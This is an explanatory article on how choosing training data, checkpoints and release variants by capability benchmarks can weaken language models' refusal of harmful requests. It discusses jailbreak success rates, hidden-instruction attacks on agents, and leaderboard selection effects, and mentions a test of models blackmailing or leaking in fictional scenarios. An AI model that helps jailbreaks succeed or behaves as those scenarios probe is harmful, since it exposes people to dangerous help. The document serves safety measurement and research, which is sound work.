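# Safety regressions when AI models and training data are chosen by capability benchmarks

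## How developers choose training data and checkpoints, and how refusal is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights (or parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Before releasing a model, developers usually compare many data recipes, which specify the sources, filtering, proportions and order of the training text. They also save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, during training. They then tend to keep the recipes and checkpoints that produce the best scores on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following or user preference.

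Developers also train most chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Capability benchmarks do not measure how reliably a model does this, so a candidate can score higher than the model it replaces while refusing harmful requests less often. A safety regression is a measured fall in safe behaviour between one version and its successor, or between the start and end of a training stage.

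Controlled training runs can show whether training choices change refusal. Outsiders can check whether released versions have got worse by testing the old one and the new one. To show that selection by capability score caused the decline, someone also needs a record of which candidates the developer had and why it kept the one it did, and few developers publish such a record.

### The stages of training and the choices in each

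*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public records of how a developer chooses training data and checkpoints. It describes a family of models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team published the models along with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, this was a mixture of about 5.9 trillion tokens, three quarters of it web pages and most of the rest academic papers and computer code. Developers have to choose the proportions, but training a full-sized model on every possible mixture would take too much computing power. The Olmo team instead trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different random mixtures. It measured how well each model predicted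 the correct answers to benchmark questions. For each task, it then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the proportions in the mixture, and used the formulas to find the mixture with the best predicted average score.

For web text, the winning mixture leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software. When tested on models with 1 billion parameters, it improved average performance but made results slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. When the team swapped in a set of tests weighted towards question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced a mixture that favoured that ability. The tests therefore determine the mixture, and a behaviour that none of them measures does not affect the choice.

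Many developers then change the data for a final window of pretraining, which the Olmo team calls midtraining. The team trained its model in this stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it synthetic problems in mathematics and code. To judge a candidate dataset, the team typically trained a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with a checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It combined promising datasets into full-length trial mixtures, and the average benchmark score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 over five rounds of these. The team also deliberately tried unbalanced mixtures. One that was heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 57.3 for the final mixture, but only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science, against 77.4. The team could see this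 trade-off only because its benchmark suite tested both areas.

A short further stage on long documents completes the base model. A base model continues text; it does not yet behave like an assistant, and it has had little training in when to decline. That comes mostly in post-training, which has three parts in Olmo 3:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts and answers, including examples of refusals.
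- Preference optimization shows it pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. The Olmo team used a common method, direct preference optimization (DPO).
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. A program scores the answers where it can, for example by running code against test cases, and another language model scores the rest.

The team chooses among candidate models at each stage of training. For the SFT stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it trained four versions at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), scored them on its evaluation suite, questioned the leading candidates by hand and merged two of them. In preference optimization, it varied the learning rate and the amount of data because scores on a task rise to a peak and then fall with further training. For the chat models, it took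 two candidates into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but had done better when staff tried it out. It ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score, then considered answer length and how they did in informal questioning, which the team calls a "vibe test".

### Ranking data recipes with small experiments

Choosing data with small models works only if small models rank data recipes in the same order as large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 recipes built from well-known public collections of text, some with code, mathematics or forum posts removed, others with stricter quality filters. The study trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on every recipe. It trained each combination with three random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements such as the initial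 weights and the order of the data, for a total of 1,050 models. It then scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge and common sense.

Their measure of success is decision accuracy. Take every possible pair of recipes and ask of each pair whether the small models pick the same winner as the large ones, where the large-scale winner is the recipe with the higher mean score over three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree:

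decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both scales ÷ all pairs

An invented example with four recipes shows the arithmetic.

| Recipe | Score of small model | Score of large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 52 |
| B | 39 | 53 |
| C | 37 | 49 |
| D | 36 | 46 |

Four recipes make six pairs. The small-model results order five pairs correctly and get A against B wrong, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. A and B are the two best recipes, so a developer who relies on these results will train on A and get a model that scores one point lower than one trained on B.

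In the real experiment, comparing the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so the comparison was wrong for about 60. Eight methods that extrapolate a trend from several small model sizes did no better with the same amount of compute. Some benchmarks were far easier to predict than others, partly because of chance variation between runs. Even at 1 billion parameters, the scores of runs that differed only in their random seed could have a standard deviation of as much as two percentage points. A benchmark is useful for choosing data when the differences between recipes are large compared with this variation.

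Decision accuracy measures agreement between small and large models' capability scores. Each of the ten benchmarks provides a fixed set of answers and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The model never writes a reply, so it cannot refuse. Suppose that, after identical fine-tuning, large models built on recipe A refused 80% of harmful requests and those built on recipe D refused 95%. Decision accuracy in the example would still be 83%, and A would still score higher than D. Magnusson and colleagues did not set out to study refusal, but they released all their models so that others could run further tests, and researchers have since used them to test safety.

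### Ranking finished variants on a leaderboard

At the end of development, a laboratory must choose which of several finished variants to release. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has been an influential guide for this choice. Visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

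Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were privately testing many unreleased model variants on the site. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the highest rating can get a higher rating without a better model. Each rating has some error because it is based on a limited number of votes, and the highest of several ratings tends to be one that is too high.

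The researchers tried this themselves by entering the same checkpoint of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. They then entered two different checkpoints of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of around 20 points or more, and the intervals overlap in both pairs, so neither gap is firm evidence of a difference in quality. This is consistent with the argument about the identical checkpoints, where any gap is luck, but it weakens the claim about the different ones. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They also had no access to the ratings of Meta's private variants, so the count of 27 shows that Meta had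 many candidates to compare, but not how it chose among them.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave inconsistent figures. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from twenty. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena added that any developer may test variants before release. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

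*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that appears to come from the operator, distinguishes between a variant that ranks first because of a lucky rating and one that ranks first because voters prefer it. The note treats luck as a small and temporary error, and finding the better model as the purpose of a benchmark. If so, private testing does steer developers towards variants that please voters, and does so more effectively as ratings become more accurate. However, a vote records which of two answers a visitor preferred, not whether the model should have answered at all. Neither side in the dispute offered any figures on refusal.

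Meta entered a variant of Llama 4 Maverick that was shaped for this audience. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, the leaderboard's operator called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

### Whether safety tests guide the choices

A developer can run a safety test throughout development and use the results to help choose among candidates, or hold the test back until the choices are final. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, recommends that every developer declare which of its tests belong to which group. A development test lets the developer reject a bad candidate, but repeated use inflates its scores. Held-out results are more accurate, but they come too late to change the choice unless the developer is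 willing to revisit it.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published post-training method, includes a table that divides its tests into development and unseen. The development column includes a set of safety tests, averaged into a single score, but the unseen column has no safety test. The team could therefore track safety while making its choices, but the table includes no test of whether the safety gains carried over to new prompts.

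It is less clear whether the Olmo 3 team used safety results to choose data and checkpoints. None of the 43 tasks in the suite that guided pretraining and midtraining tests safety. However, the team also gave models trained on its trial midtraining mixtures a quick round of SFT and scored them on its post-training suite, so a safety result could have influenced the choice of mixture. In post-training, the team ran six safety tests during development and held four back, and it reported a safety score beside the capability scores for every stage. In describing how it ranked checkpoints, the team refers to an "average score" but does not say whether this includes safety. The informal questioning was meant to catch undesirable behaviour that the suite had missed, and might have caught a loss of refusals, but it had no pass mark.

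To choose data for SFT, Ettinger and colleagues added one category at a time to a base mixture and averaged the scores on eight capability tests. The base mixture scored 29.0. Adding ordinary chat data gave the highest average, 30.9, and adding safety data gave the lowest, 27.0, so selecting strictly by this average would have excluded the safety data first. Nearly all of the drop from adding safety data came from two tests, one of coding (23.2 down to 14.0) and one of instruction following (61.7 down to 56.0).

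The team kept the safety data because its rule was to include some of every dataset that helped on at least one test. The final mixture for the chat models contains about 110,000 safety prompts out of 2.15 million. Adding safety data does not always lower capability scores. In the parallel experiment for the reasoning models, it raised the capability average from 39.2 to 40.9.

The safety scores by stage, where higher is safer, moved in different directions for the two kinds of model.

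| Model | After SFT | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 7 billion | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Chat, 32 billion | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Reasoning, 7 billion | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Reasoning, 32 billion | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Both chat models' safety scores ended two to three points below where SFT had left them, while their scores on a standard mathematics test rose by about twenty points. Both reasoning models became safer by the same measure, and when the team ran reinforcement learning on the larger one for longer, its safety score rose to 83.6. The reinforcement learning prompts had no safety category in either case. Later training for capability can evidently raise or lower safety. The safety scores are averages over several tests, so a three-point fall could mean more harmful answers, more refusals of harmless questions, or both.

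### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers measure refusal in several ways. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is better. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, which often happens when an innocent question contains an alarming word, as in "How do I kill a process on my computer?" Users may word harmful prompts plainly or disguise them, for example as a scene in a novel. Disguised prompts that get past a model's training are called jailbreaks. Refusal robustness is how reliably the model declines both plain and disguised harmful prompts.

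The following results are invented. A tester gives 100 prompts of each type to an old and a new version of a model. A grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, labels every answer. Graders make mistakes, but all the labels in this example are correct.

| Prompts | Outcome | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | Refused | 90 | 86 |
| | Harmful answer | 6 | 3 |
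| | Neither | 4 | 11 |
| Harmful, disguised | Refused | 80 | 65 |
| | Harmful answer | 12 | 27 |
| | Neither | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless | Refused | 20 | 6 |

The row marked "Neither" covers harmless answers that are not refusals, such as vague generalities or a pointer to a helpline. On the plainly worded prompts, the new version refuses less often (86% against 90%) because it more often gives a harmless reply instead of a flat refusal. Its attack success rate still halved, from 6% to 3%, so someone who looked only at refusals would report a regression on these prompts even though harmful answers became less common.

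On the disguised prompts, the new version is worse by either measure, and its attack success rate has more than doubled, from 12% to 27%. But over-refusal has dropped from 20% to 6%, a change users would notice at once and would probably welcome.

The measured change in safety depends on how the tester scores the answers. Over all 200 harmful prompts, the attack success rate rises from 9% to 15%. Some studies count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. Under that rule, the same answers give a rise from 15% to 24.5%. A tester could instead compute a single safety score that gives one point for each harmful prompt that draws no harmful answer and one for each harmless prompt that the model answers. The old version would then score 262 out of 300 (87.3%) and the new version 264 (88%), even though the new version is more than twice as easy to jailbreak. A developer who adds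 this score to its selection average will still choose the new version, even though the average now includes a measure of safety.

These figures describe the model's own behaviour. A company that runs a model as an online service usually adds system-level safeguards, such as a filter that blocks suspicious prompts or a monitor that stops a harmful answer before the user sees it. Suppose the company adds a filter along with the new version, and the filter stops 20 of the 27 harmful answers to disguised prompts. Users now get 7 harmful answers per 100 disguised prompts, down from 12. A tester who can reach only the service will see an improvement, even though the model itself has become less safe. To find out what training did, a tester has to compare both versions without the filter, or both behind the same one. This matters when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads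 them can run the model without a filter.

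## Why choosing by a capability score can lower refusal robustness

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models, such as checkpoints, finished variants or models trained on different data recipes, and keeps the one with the highest capability score. The developer never looks at the candidates' safety scores, which are the percentages of harmful prompts they refuse. Whether this choice lowers safety on average depends on the correlation between the two scores across the candidates, written ρ (rho), which runs from −1 to +1. If ρ is negative, the more capable candidates tend to refuse less, and if it is positive, they tend to refuse more. If ρ is zero, capability doesn't help predict refusal.

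### A simple model of the choice

Assume that the candidates are independent and that their two scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). A candidate's safety score S is then

S = μ + σ_S × (ρ × C + √(1 − ρ²) × e)

Here μ is the candidates' average safety score and σ_S is its standard deviation. C is the candidate's capability, in standard deviations above the average. The last term, e, is the part of its safety that has nothing to do with capability, and it averages zero. The developer picks the highest C and takes whatever e comes with it, so the winner's expected safety is

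μ + ρ × σ_S × M

where M is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 20, M is about 1.87.

A realistic value for σ_S is 3.5 percentage points, the spread between data recipes that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured in how often small models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. With 20 candidates, the model then gives these results:

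| ρ | Winner's expected safety, compared with the average candidate | Chance that the winner is at least 3.5 points below average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.0 points lower | 32% |
| 0 | no difference | 16% |
| +0.3 | 2.0 points higher | 5% |

When ρ is zero, the winner's refusal rate is a random draw from the candidates' rates. Gains and losses cancel over many releases, but about one release in six will have a refusal rate at least 3.5 points below the candidate average. When ρ is −0.3, the expected loss grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with five to 2.6 points with a hundred.

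The model compares the winner with the other candidates, whereas a safety regression is a fall from the previous version. If the whole batch had better safety training than the old model, the winner may be safer than its predecessor even when ρ is negative. The independence assumption overstates the effect of selection when the candidates are checkpoints from one training run, because they resemble each other and 20 of them offer less choice than 20 separate models. Noise in the capability score pulls ρ towards zero, since the developer is then selecting partly on luck. The spread of 3.5 points is probably too small for models trained only once, because it describes averages over several models per recipe. Chang and colleagues found that a single model typically lies another 3.44 points from its recipe's average.

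The same model shows how much capability a developer loses by adding a safety condition. Suppose the developer first discards every candidate that fails a safety test, half of the 20 pass, and capability and safety scores are independent. The developer then picks the most capable of the remaining ten, and the winner's expected capability falls from 1.87 to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If capability scores have a standard deviation of two points, that is a loss of about 0.7 points. If the test is error-free and the pass mark is the average safety score, expected safety rises by 2.8 points. The capability loss is larger when ρ is negative, because the candidates that pass tend to be less capable. At ρ = −0.3, the winner's expected capability is about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

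### Equal scores, different behaviour

Chance can affect refusal this much because models with similar capability scores can differ widely in what they refuse. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's test but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrated it in image classifiers, including medical ones. Changing only the random seed could produce models that scored about the same on the ordinary test but coped very differently with corrupted images. Larger models trained on more data still had the problem.

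Chang and colleagues found something similar in refusal. They gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed of their pretraining run, then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models built on the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984). The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data. Only 27% of pairs of models from different runs had the same most effective attack template, out of 91.

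Released models with similar capability scores can differ much more in safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares models on AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful multi-step tasks. In the paper's scoring, an agent that completes none of the work gets 1. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.78 and Mistral Large 0.24, although their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, were 46.7% and 44.0%. Part of this gap may reflect failure rather than refusal, since a failed attempt counts as safe. The two developers may also have had different aims for their safety training. In either case, a buyer could not have predicted the gap from the GPQA scores.

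### Three routes to a loss

The model with the highest capability score may refuse less often by chance, because of its random seed or data order. A developer can test this by retraining the same recipe with several new seeds. If the new models refuse as often as the other candidates, the recipe did not cause the drop. If chance is the only cause, refusal robustness should also improve about as often as it declines over many releases.

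In a real trade-off, the same change raises capability and weakens refusal. The learning rate used in fine-tuning is a likely example. In *DataRx* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models for specific tasks, the higher of two learning rates generally gave better task accuracy. The study suggests that earlier work may have underestimated the damage to safety partly because it used low learning rates. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that practitioners usually choose such settings by loss or accuracy on a validation set, so they would tend to choose the higher, more damaging rate. Evidence for a trade-off would be a steady fall in refusal as capability rises across a series of runs, with several seeds at each setting.

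A trade-off between safety and reasoning under one training recipe may disappear under another. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough for strong safety, and that reasoning accuracy stayed stable at every amount of safety data tested. The safety training did increase over-refusal, but mixing in 100 harmless examples reduced it significantly.

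A developer who keeps only the data that raises benchmark scores may discard the examples that teach refusal. *Tulu 3* reports that removing its safety data left most skills roughly the same but changed the safety average, so a developer who measured only those skills would have seen no reason to keep the data. Scores for user preference can even slightly favour removal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding some safety examples did not harm general capabilities. On ordinary instructions, however, a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, seemed to give higher scores to the version trained without those examples.

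At least one developer has described choosing training data this way. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* reports that removing the "in-built alignment" of the training datasets raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions graded by a language model. It adds that the model is likely to produce problematic text as a result. The card is good evidence of why Hugging Face made the change, but it gives no refusal rates with and without it.

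An investigator trying to confirm this route in another model would need the developer's record of what data it removed and why, plus a training run with that data restored. If refusal recovers and capability holds steady, there was no real trade-off between them. The route can also lower refusal when ρ is zero, because if the developer removes the safety data from every candidate, average refusal falls and no choice among the candidates will restore it.

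### What studies have found about the sign of ρ

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic attempt to measure how capability scores correlate with safety scores. They were worried about companies presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and results on a range of safety tests.

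The answers depended heavily on the test. Knowledge of everyday ethics rose with capability (+0.82), while resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly. Later studies compared capability with other kinds of safety:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models acting as agents would use harmful tools, and compared the results with leaderboard ratings.
- *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported a public competition to make AI agents break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plotted its results against GPQA scores.
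- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reported another competition, in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent reads while working. This is a different failure from answering a harmful request.
- Wang and colleagues combined GPQA with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and compared the result with safety under three jailbreak templates.

In this table, a positive correlation means that the more capable models were safer.

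| Study | Safety measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| | Jailbreaks refined by an attacker model | −0.43 |
| | Computer-generated strings added to the prompt | −0.28 |
| *PropensityBench* | Use of harmful tools | +0.10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on agents | about +0.31 |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Hidden instructions | +0.31 |
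| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak templates, 21 models | +0.08 |
| | Jailbreak templates, 41 models | +0.34 |

There is little evidence that the move from negative to positive is a trend. With 26 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.39 or below about −0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the three negative correlations is. The +0.31 for hidden instructions is also not significant (p = 0.3). Wang and colleagues' result for 41 models has a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60, and the change from their smaller panel could be chance. They had already seen one correlation disappear with more models. The correlation between AgentHarm and another safety benchmark was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but +0.02 with 18.

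ρ may also depend on which safety test is used. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability tend to rank models alike, while tests that share a safety label often do not. On Wang and colleagues' smaller panel, the same capability score had a correlation of +0.08 with jailbreak safety and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

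A bigger difficulty is that all these studies compare released models, mostly from different companies, while the ρ in the selection model applies to one company's candidates before release. Wang and colleagues came a little closer by calculating the jailbreak correlation separately for six developers with at least four models each. The average was +0.26, but these models had still passed whatever safety checks their developers use.

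### An experiment that left safety out of the task

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced something much more like a pool of candidates. They gave each of ten AI agents the same 30-billion-parameter base model, a budget of computing time, and up to six days to train the strongest model it could. The agents chose their own data and picked checkpoints with tests they wrote themselves. The instructions did not mention safety.

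The researchers then tested the ten models on StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower is safer. The base model scored 16.9. Three of the ten agents produced less safe models, which scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, while the other seven models scored 12.2 or less. Choosing the top model would have avoided the problem, because the model that came first both on capability benchmarks and in visitors' votes was one of the safer seven. The three worst were in the middle of the benchmark ranking, and one of them came second in the votes. Ten models, each trained once, are too few to estimate ρ, but these results do not suggest a strong negative value.

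In a second stage, each agent received the user preference votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. One model's rating rose by 68 points relative to a fixed reference model, but it became much less safe, with its StrongREJECT score rising from 2.6 to 24.5. The model with the largest rating gain, 172 points, became safer, and its StrongREJECT score fell from 12.2 to 1.2. No comparison group had the extra three days without the votes, so the experiment cannot show that the votes caused either change.

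### Whether stronger models refuse more reliably

One objection to this concern is that ρ should be positive, because a stronger model should be better at seeing through a disguise and applying the rules it has learned. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for this objection. Across more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models, jailbreak attempts succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. In the competition with hidden instructions, attacks also succeeded less often on stronger Claude models, with success rates of 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5.

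However, Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger models are also better attackers, so a capable target's advantage shrinks as attackers' models improve. Other model families do not show the same order. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of trials and against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. The UK AI Security Institute concluded from its own testing that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If a company puts the most effort into its flagship model, capability and refusal robustness would be positively correlated even if capability did not itself improve refusal.

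Greater capability can also make each failure worse. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the base model and one of the trained models refused similar shares of the harmful requests (61% and 63%), but the trained model's harmful-help score was about twice as high (34.4 against 16.9). When the base model did not refuse, it seldom wrote anything useful.

The objection is weakest when developers are choosing among the last few candidates for a release. Those candidates may differ by only a point or two on a benchmark, whereas Panfilov and colleagues compared models across a wide range of sizes and abilities. A gap that small is unlikely to make one candidate much better at recognising a disguised request, and a different random seed can easily change the score by more.

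## Experiments that vary the pretraining data

Two studies from 2026 found that pretraining data affects how often a model refuses harmful requests, even though a base model has had little training in when to refuse. Each study pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters on different data, gave them all the same safety training, and compared how often they refused. Chang and colleagues compared whole data recipes, while *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) changed only the last 1% or so of the data. Neither study chose its data by capability score.

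### How much the recipe affects the failure rate

Chang and colleagues started with the largest models that Magnusson and colleagues had released, which were pretrained on 25 data recipes with three random seeds per recipe. They put each of the 75 base models through SFT and DPO twice, using the same examples in a different order each time. About 110,000 of the examples were on safety.

Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. An automatic grader called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate is the share of answers that WildGuard did not label as refusals, so a vague but harmless reply counts as a failure.

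Failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs of the same recipe, and 2.1 between two fine-tuned copies of the same run. The variances (the squares of these figures) add up to about 24, about half of which comes from the recipe. After correcting for grading errors, the shares are as follows.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
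|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Order of the fine-tuning examples | 19% | 11–37% |

With only 25 recipes, the intervals are too wide to show that the recipe matters more than the run. One recipe kept only the 3% of web documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its models failed on 66% of answers, while failure rates for the other 24 recipes ranged from 46% to 58%. A looser version that kept the top 10% had a failure rate of 52%, so strict filtering does not fully explain the result.

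The grader, WildGuard, overcounts failures, which is a bigger problem. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and agreed with only about half of the failures WildGuard had reported, although it had missed very few real ones. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. The correction assumes that WildGuard's error rates are the same for every recipe, and about 16 hand-labelled answers per recipe are too few to test that.

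When Chang and colleagues used a second grader, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share of the variance fell to 23% and the run's share rose to 49%. In another hand-labelled sample, Qwen3Guard was right about 60% of the time when the two graders disagreed. The recipe probably has some effect on the failure rate, but the figure of 49% depends heavily on the grader.

The choice of safety examples affected the failure rate much more than the recipe did. For three recipes, the researchers replaced the safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public collections. The failure rate measured by WildGuard fell by 24 points on one recipe, 16 on another and 14 on the third. All the comparisons between recipes used a single set of safety examples, so a different set might change the size of the gaps or the order of the recipes.

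### Why models trained on the same recipe fail on different prompts

Chang and colleagues also measured whether pairs of models failed on the same prompts, by correlating their failure rates across prompts. The correlation does not depend on how often each model fails overall, so it would still be 1 if one model failed exactly ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt. The recipe can therefore greatly change how often a model fails while barely changing which prompts it fails on.

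| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same recipe and same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same recipe, different runs | 0.811 |
| Different recipes | 0.779 |

Changing the run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in this order for all 25 recipes. The gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and in a check with human labels on four models.

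The random seed does not explain the effect of the run. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice with the original seed, which fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences made the weights diverge from the first training step. After safety training, models from these repeat runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with the original. That is much closer to the 0.814 between runs with different seeds on this recipe than to the 0.985 between models from a single run. Runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were no more alike than runs that shared neither.

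The pattern of failures therefore seems to depend on the path a training run happens to take. A developer who retrains a model from scratch with the same data and seed should expect different weak points.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activity, in which a direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A prompt's position along this direction partly predicts whether the model will refuse, and the same prompt has different positions in different runs. When the researchers replaced the positions in one model with those from another run, the first model's failures became more like the second's. This closed about half of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for a single run. The experiment covered only one recipe, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between runs comes from differences in how strongly each model represents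 a prompt as something to refuse.

This limits what a developer can learn by attacking a single model. A prompt that succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model succeeded that often on 75% of models from the same run, but on only 61% of models from another run of the same recipe and 59% of models from other recipes. Changing the safety examples made even more difference than changing the run. Models built on the same run but with different safety examples had a correlation of only 0.558.

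### Why one model per recipe can give the wrong order

Pretraining is expensive, so a developer comparing the safety of models from two recipes may train only one model on each. Chang and colleagues measured how often this gives the wrong answer. They had six models per recipe, which allowed 36 single-model comparisons for each of the 300 pairs of recipes. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two models' failure rates were in the opposite order from their recipes' six-model averages.

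The standard deviations explain why. A single model differs from its recipe's average because of both its pretraining run and its fine-tuning order, and together these give a typical error of

√(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 points

Each of the two models being compared has an error of this size, so the typical error in the difference between them is √2 × 3.4, or about 4.9 points. The real differences between recipes are no larger, since recipe averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points and so typically differ by √2 × 3.5, also about 4.9 points. If two recipes really differ by 3 points and the errors follow a bell curve, comparing one model from each will rank the recipes wrongly about 27% of the time. In the data, the order was wrong in 45% of comparisons between recipes less than one point apart, and in under 1% when the gap was at least eight points.

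Additional pretraining runs reduce the error more than additional rounds of fine-tuning do.

| Pretraining runs per recipe | Fine-tuned models per run | Typical error in the recipe's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 points |

Reducing the error to one point would take about 12 pretraining runs per recipe. Each pretraining run took about 745 hours of processor time, compared with 30 for fine-tuning, so repeating pretraining is more useful than repeating fine-tuning but takes about 25 times as much processor time. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an older processor. The processor time required is also why there is no comparable experiment on models of the size that companies release.

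A developer looking at capability scores may not notice the problem, because these scores vary less between runs. The average score on the ten OLMES benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs of the same recipe.

### Changing only the end of pretraining

Lu and colleagues studied a much smaller change. They took a partly trained OLMo 2 model that had seen about 49 billion tokens and made six copies, or branches. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens from a single source:

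- ordinary web text
- web text chosen with a different filter
- writing about how AI systems should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts
- web pages about mathematics
- synthetic educational text

The team then fine-tuned all six branches with the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. They followed this with DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by another AI model. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

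After SFT, the web-text and safety-text branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. No branch differed significantly from the safety-text branch on refusal, although a comparison with three seeds can detect only large differences. A developer testing the models at this stage would have had little reason to expect them to behave differently later.

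To measure what happened next, Lu and colleagues defined refusal erosion as the fall in the refusal rate during a later training stage:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the later stage

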